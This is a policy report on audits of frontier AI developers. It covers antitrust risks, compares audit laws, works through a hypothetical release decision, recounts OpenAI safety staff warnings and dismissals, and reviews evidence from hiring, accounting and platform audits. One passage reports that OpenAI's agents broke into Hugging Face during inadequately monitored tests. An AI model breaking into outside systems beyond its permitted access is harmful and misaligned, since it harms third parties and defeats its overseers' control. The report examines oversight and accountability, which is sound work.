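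As Mascellino reports, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those standards could give auditors something to audit against, but the meetings also create a legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use the same test for biological risk is probably lawful, but an agreement not to release a stronger model before June looks much more like limiting supply.

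Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, holding that arguments that competition itself is harmful should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would get much the same answer.

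Companies can also use standards to shut out rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit paid for 230 people to join a standards association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. A group of AI developers could similarly choose a safety standard that its members already meet but open-weight models cannot.

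Developers can reduce the danger by letting independent experts write the standards, keeping prices and launch dates out of the discussion, and letting each company decide alone how to respond. A 2004 federal law limits the damages that standards organisations may have to pay if they follow open procedures and notify the government, but it does not give the same protection to the companies that take part.

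Audits raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown, because each company can hire an auditor without making an agreement with its rivals. The auditor must still be careful not to pass sensitive information between companies. If it told OpenAI when Anthropic's new model would be ready, it could help the two coordinate without direct contact. A law requiring every large developer to be audited avoids much of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

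### The measures compared

| Measure | Criteria | Independence | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Whether the company's controls work | Required but not defined | Left to the company and auditor | Report to a board committee; no public report required | None |
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | Section 10, including the company's own framework | Company chooses and pays; no financial interest or results-based fee | Necessary materials, unredacted | Company publishes a summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
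| New York S10373; proposed | The company's framework, its clarity, redactions and public statements | Company chooses and pays; state accreditation from 2029 | Necessary materials; state sets the level | Reviewer publishes a summary within 60 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit; proposed | The company's framework, which must meet federal minimums | Company chooses and pays; no financial interest or results-based fee | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Company publishes a summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million a day |
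| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment; proposed | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Company chooses a federally licensed IVO | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | As for the compliance audit, but government can review redactions | Up to $1 million a day; emergency suspension if risk is imminent |
| EU code of practice; voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The model's systemic risks | Company chooses qualified, independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access | Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

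## What regular audits would change inside AI companies

A developer that expects a single audit can improve its practices for the audit and then return to its old habits. If an auditor comes every year, the company has to keep records and assign responsibility throughout the year, because nobody can properly reconstruct a release decision ten months later. Regular audits should therefore have much of their effect before the auditor arrives.

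### A release without an auditor

Suppose Tarn has told customers that version 5 of its chatbot will launch on 1 June. Tarn's policy allows at most five dangerous answers per 1,000 requests in the biology test. The safety team runs the test in the last week of May and finds nine dangerous answers per 1,000. The head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch, asks whether all nine really count. After an hour on the phone, the safety team agrees that four are borderline. That leaves five, so version 5 launches on time and the system card reports that it passed.

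Nobody at Tarn has lied. One biologist argued on the call that all nine answers were dangerous, but nobody took notes, and she left the company in the autumn. If a customer asks a year later why four of the answers didn't count, nobody at Tarn will be able to explain.

### How OpenAI's staff describe release pressure

Two OpenAI employees described similar pressure to the New York Times. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the newspaper's account, they emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. They warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

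OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster. His reply is compatible with the employees' account. Their warning reached the executives, but apparently nobody could make them deal with it before the tests continued.

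David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed the software habit of releasing first and repairing later, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

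OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

These accounts come from a few people at one company, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of its staff. OpenAI can also stop a launch without an auditor. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. But it did so after a summer of break-ins, with legislators and reporters watching, so this doesn't show what OpenAI would do in a quieter year.

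Robinson's criticism is also a problem for supporters of audits. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he does not think new laws and regulations are enough. He spent years producing detailed public safety reports and still concluded that the company was careless, so better documents alone are unlikely to satisfy him. To do that, an audit would have to change who makes decisions and how much time they have.

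### Records and signatures

Tarn's first change would be to record each release decision as it is made, including the test result, the limit set beforehand, the reason for the decision and any objections. Software would date each entry and keep earlier versions, so nobody could quietly rewrite it. Recording the decision immediately matters because later events affect how people remember it. The people on the call will remember having been confident if version 5 causes no trouble, but several will remember having had doubts if it helps someone make a weapon.

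Staff may still discuss their real disagreements by phone, where they go unrecorded. An auditor can check for this by interviewing two people about the same decision and comparing their accounts with the file. A file that records no disagreement across 20 releases would also be suspicious.

Each claim in a system card should have a named person who signs that the evidence supports it. Having to sign gives that person a good reason to ask where the evidence came from. Since 2002, US law has similarly required the chief executive and finance chief of every public company to certify its accounts personally, and wilfully certifying false ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. Many of these executives now ask the managers below them to sign for their own parts of the accounts.

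Requiring a signature can also make the signer a scapegoat. If Tarn's biologist would lose her job for refusing to sign, the requirement only gives the company someone to blame if the claim is wrong. She needs the right to refuse, and if she does, Tarn must either leave the claim out or explain her refusal to the board.

Someone must also take over responsibility for a claim when its owner resigns. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists a series of departures that began with Jan Leike in May 2024, when the company dissolved the team he led. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded what seems to have been that team's successor. The second team's former leader, Josh Achiam, later resigned, and within days another safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving too. If the owner of a claim leaves Tarn, a new owner should review the evidence and sign the claim again within a month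 or so. Otherwise Tarn may keep publishing claims that nobody still working there has checked.

### Who can stop a release

The person who approves a model's safety should not report to anyone whose success depends on the launch date. OpenAI partly does this already. Its Safety Systems team runs evaluations, attacks models to find weaknesses, builds safeguards and handles deployment decisions, according to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026). Robinson's group within that team wrote the system cards. This structure keeps the decision away from the product team, but people may end up judging safeguards their own colleagues built. The separation also achieves little if executives above both teams insist on the original date.

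Tarn could let its safety team build and test the safeguards but have a separate official, who reports to the board, approve them. The chief executive could overrule this official only in writing, with a copy to the board the same day. An executive who has to explain a decision to the board will probably overrule less often, though a determined one still could. With a separate approver, engineers may come to see safety as somebody else's job, so the engineers should still have to run the tests and sign for the results.

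An internal audit function would check all this between outside audits. Internal auditors are employees who examine other departments' work and report to the board. They would check whether the safety team, which assesses whether the model is dangerous, ran the right test, kept to the limit and followed up on the result. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function but doesn't require them to use it for AI safety. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier developers needed one, partly because employees could take their concerns to it.

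The board also needs a committee that receives the outside auditor's findings before managers can soften them. The committee should meet the auditor without executives, then require a written response with a date for each repair. The White House accord asks companies for such a committee, but meeting every three months would be too slow for urgent findings, so the auditor also needs a way to call the directors together at once.

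### Release dates that leave time for a review

Tarn should announce a launch date only after the model passes its safety test, because a delay does more harm once a date has been promised. Suppose one release in four fails the test and needs three weeks for repairs and a new test. If Tarn announces a date that assumes the model will pass, it will break a quarter of its promises or be tempted to pass a model that should fail. If it adds three spare weeks to every schedule, it will keep its promises but waste those weeks on three releases out of four. If it waits until the model passes to announce the date, it will break no promises, and the average delay will be 0.75 weeks.

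Large customers may dislike the uncertainty, and a competitor may announce first. Tarn could give customers an approximate date, such as "this summer". Tarn would lose less if every large developer faced an audit, because its rivals would have to leave time for a review too.

### Staff who can speak to auditors

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody had put it in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.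 Wang said the company had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had tried and failed to get it removed.

OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

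Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either. An engineer who has heard both versions may decide it is safest to tell an auditor as little as possible. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was already having this effect on their former colleagues.

A written agreement could protect both the employee and the company. Tarn would tell staff before an audit that they may discuss anything within its scope, and list the few exceptions, such as passwords. The auditor would choose whom to interview and would not tell managers who had said what. If Tarn wanted to dismiss someone who had worked with the auditor in the past year, the board committee would first examine the evidence. Tarn could still fire an employee who had leaked secrets, and it would have better proof of its reasons.

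### The same release with an auditor

With these changes, Tarn writes down in April which answers will count as dangerous, including borderline ones. It tests version 5 in the first week of May and again gets nine dangerous answers. The head of product disputes four of them. A second biologist, who doesn't know which four, grades all nine and finds seven dangerous. The first biologist refuses to sign the claim that the model passed, and the approving official stops the release.

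Engineers spend two weeks improving the filter. The safety team then sends 1,000 new requests, gets two dangerous answers and signs the claim. Tarn announces a launch on 8 June. The release comes a week later than it would have without an auditor, and customers get a safer model. The next spring, the outside auditor picks this release at random and can follow the whole decision in an afternoon.

Tarn could also satisfy many auditors with much less effort, and its files would look equally good. It could set the limit at ten dangerous answers, have a junior employee sign for the result and keep the real discussion off the record.

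### Michael Power on ritual auditing

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors cannot observe most of what such organisations do, so they examine each organisation's own systems for controlling its work. An auditor might check that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing mistakes without finding out whether its patients recover. Organisations then learn to produce what auditors can check, such as written procedures.

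Power described two ways this can go wrong. In what he called decoupling, a special department deals with the auditors while everyone else works as before. The junior employee who signs for Tarn's biology test is an example. In colonisation, the audit distorts the real work. If ten safety researchers at Tarn each spend one day a week documenting old tests, the company loses the equivalent of two researchers who could be looking for new dangers.

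He also observed that an audit failure usually leads to demands for more audits. People rarely ask whether an audit could have detected the problem, and a clean report may reassure them enough that they stop asking other questions.

Power's argument is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that audits never work. Much of his material came from British public services, where new audits partly replaced trust in doctors and teachers who already had professional standards. AI developers have no comparable standards for audits to displace. His theory is also hard to refute, since a sceptic can dismiss a clean audit as empty and the faults in a critical one as trivial. Studies that measured what companies did are more useful.

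### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes close to Power's description. Since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret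 it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The low count does not prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used such tools, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The good scores are also hard to interpret, since an employer with a bad result can decide that the law does not apply to its tool. *Auditing the Use of Language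 Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another study, which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The city's enforcement did little to help. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined its record from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Applicants who don't know that a machine rejected them will rarely complain, so an agency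 that waits for complaints will miss most of their cases. The city agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

Frontier developers should find it harder to escape in this way, because Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide who needs an audit, and the leading companies are well known. But the Illinois law also lacks a pass mark, since a developer still writes most of the policy that the auditor judges it against.

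### What the Sarbanes-Oxley control audits achieved

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has produced better results, and researchers have studied it for two decades. It requires managers of public companies to assess each year whether their internal controls would prevent or catch important errors in the accounts. A control might be a rule that two people must approve any payment above $10,000. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Auditing how an AI company decides on a release is much more like auditing these controls than like checking accounts.

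Companies complained loudly about the cost. In a survey by Financial Executives International, a professional body, 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion reported spending an average of $4.36 million on the first year's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2009 that after it simplified the rules, the average cost for companies with the outside audit fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

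In a 2008 study, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that companies that repaired weak controls later reported more reliable earnings. In a 2009 study, they found that when auditors changed their opinion of a company's controls, the return that shareholders demanded then changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. If fixing its controls lowered that return by one percentage point, a company raising $1 billion would save $10 million a year, several times the cost of the audit. Well-run companies may be quicker both to repair controls and to improve in other ways, so the audits probably don't account for all of these benefits.

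Peter Iliev avoided much of that difficulty in 2010 by comparing small companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 applied. Those above it reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests the rule changed their conduct. But their market value fell on balance, so for small companies the costs seem to have exceeded the benefits.

Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside audit in 2010. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in future earnings because some did not repair weak controls. The second figure depends on an estimate of what those companies would have done under audit, so it is much less certain than the first.

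Compliance with Section 404 is also partly a formality. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found in 2012 that only a minority had admitted the weakness at the time. With Biyu Wu, they found in 2015 that companies which had admitted weaknesses were more likely to face lawsuits and lose their managers than those which had kept quiet. Companies therefore had reason to keep quiet, and AI developers could have the same reason if one that reports a faulty safeguard suffers more than one whose fault emerges after an accident.

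### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of social networks, search engines and online shops with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays an independent auditor, who checks whether it has met its duties, including the duty to reduce serious risks to the public. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

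The Act also requires changes inside companies. Each large platform must have a compliance department separate from its operations. The head of that department reports directly to the board, and nobody can remove that person without the board's approval. Tarn's approving official would need much the same protection.

The evidence on conduct is thin so far. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and nobody has compared audited platforms with similar unaudited ones. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, but auditors in the first round had few agreed benchmarks for those words. Auditors can check whether a platform has an advertising archive much more easily than they can judge whether it has done enough to protect children.

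In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly over faults in its advertising archive. The Commission had opened its investigation in 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. The fine therefore shows that the regulator was willing to act, but not that it needed an auditor to identify the problems.

### When an audit changes conduct

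Audits had measurable effects where companies could not decide for themselves whether the law covered them and auditors had a definite standard to apply. Section 404 and the pollution audits in Gujarat met both conditions, and both systems also had someone checking the auditors. Local Law 144 let employers decide whether it covered them and set no pass mark.

A bad finding must also have a consequence, but the size of the penalty matters less than which companies receive it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator often closed plants like them. Under Section 404, companies have suffered more for admitting a fault than for hiding it, which gives them a reason to hide faults. An AI developer that reports and repairs a faulty safeguard should therefore face a much smaller penalty than one that conceals it, and auditors should look hardest at companies that report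 no faults.

Under these conditions, an audit could probably stop Tarn from moving a limit after seeing the results, a change that resembles breaking a financial control. There is less reason to expect an audit to make Tarn choose a good limit in the first place while AI has no accepted standard for one.

No frontier developer has been through regular compulsory audits of its safety decisions, so nobody knows whether signatures would make staff more careful or only more defensive, or whether a board committee would stop a profitable launch. No one has shown that audited developers have fewer accidents, either. Because there are only a handful of companies and few serious accidents, finding out could take many years.

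Researchers could learn something sooner by tracking how often a developer delays a release after a bad test, how often it changes a limit after seeing the result, and how long it takes to repair a fault. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they feel free to speak to an auditor, much as Boeing's survey asked about undue pressure. Developers would have to start collecting these figures in 2027 to record how they behave before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.
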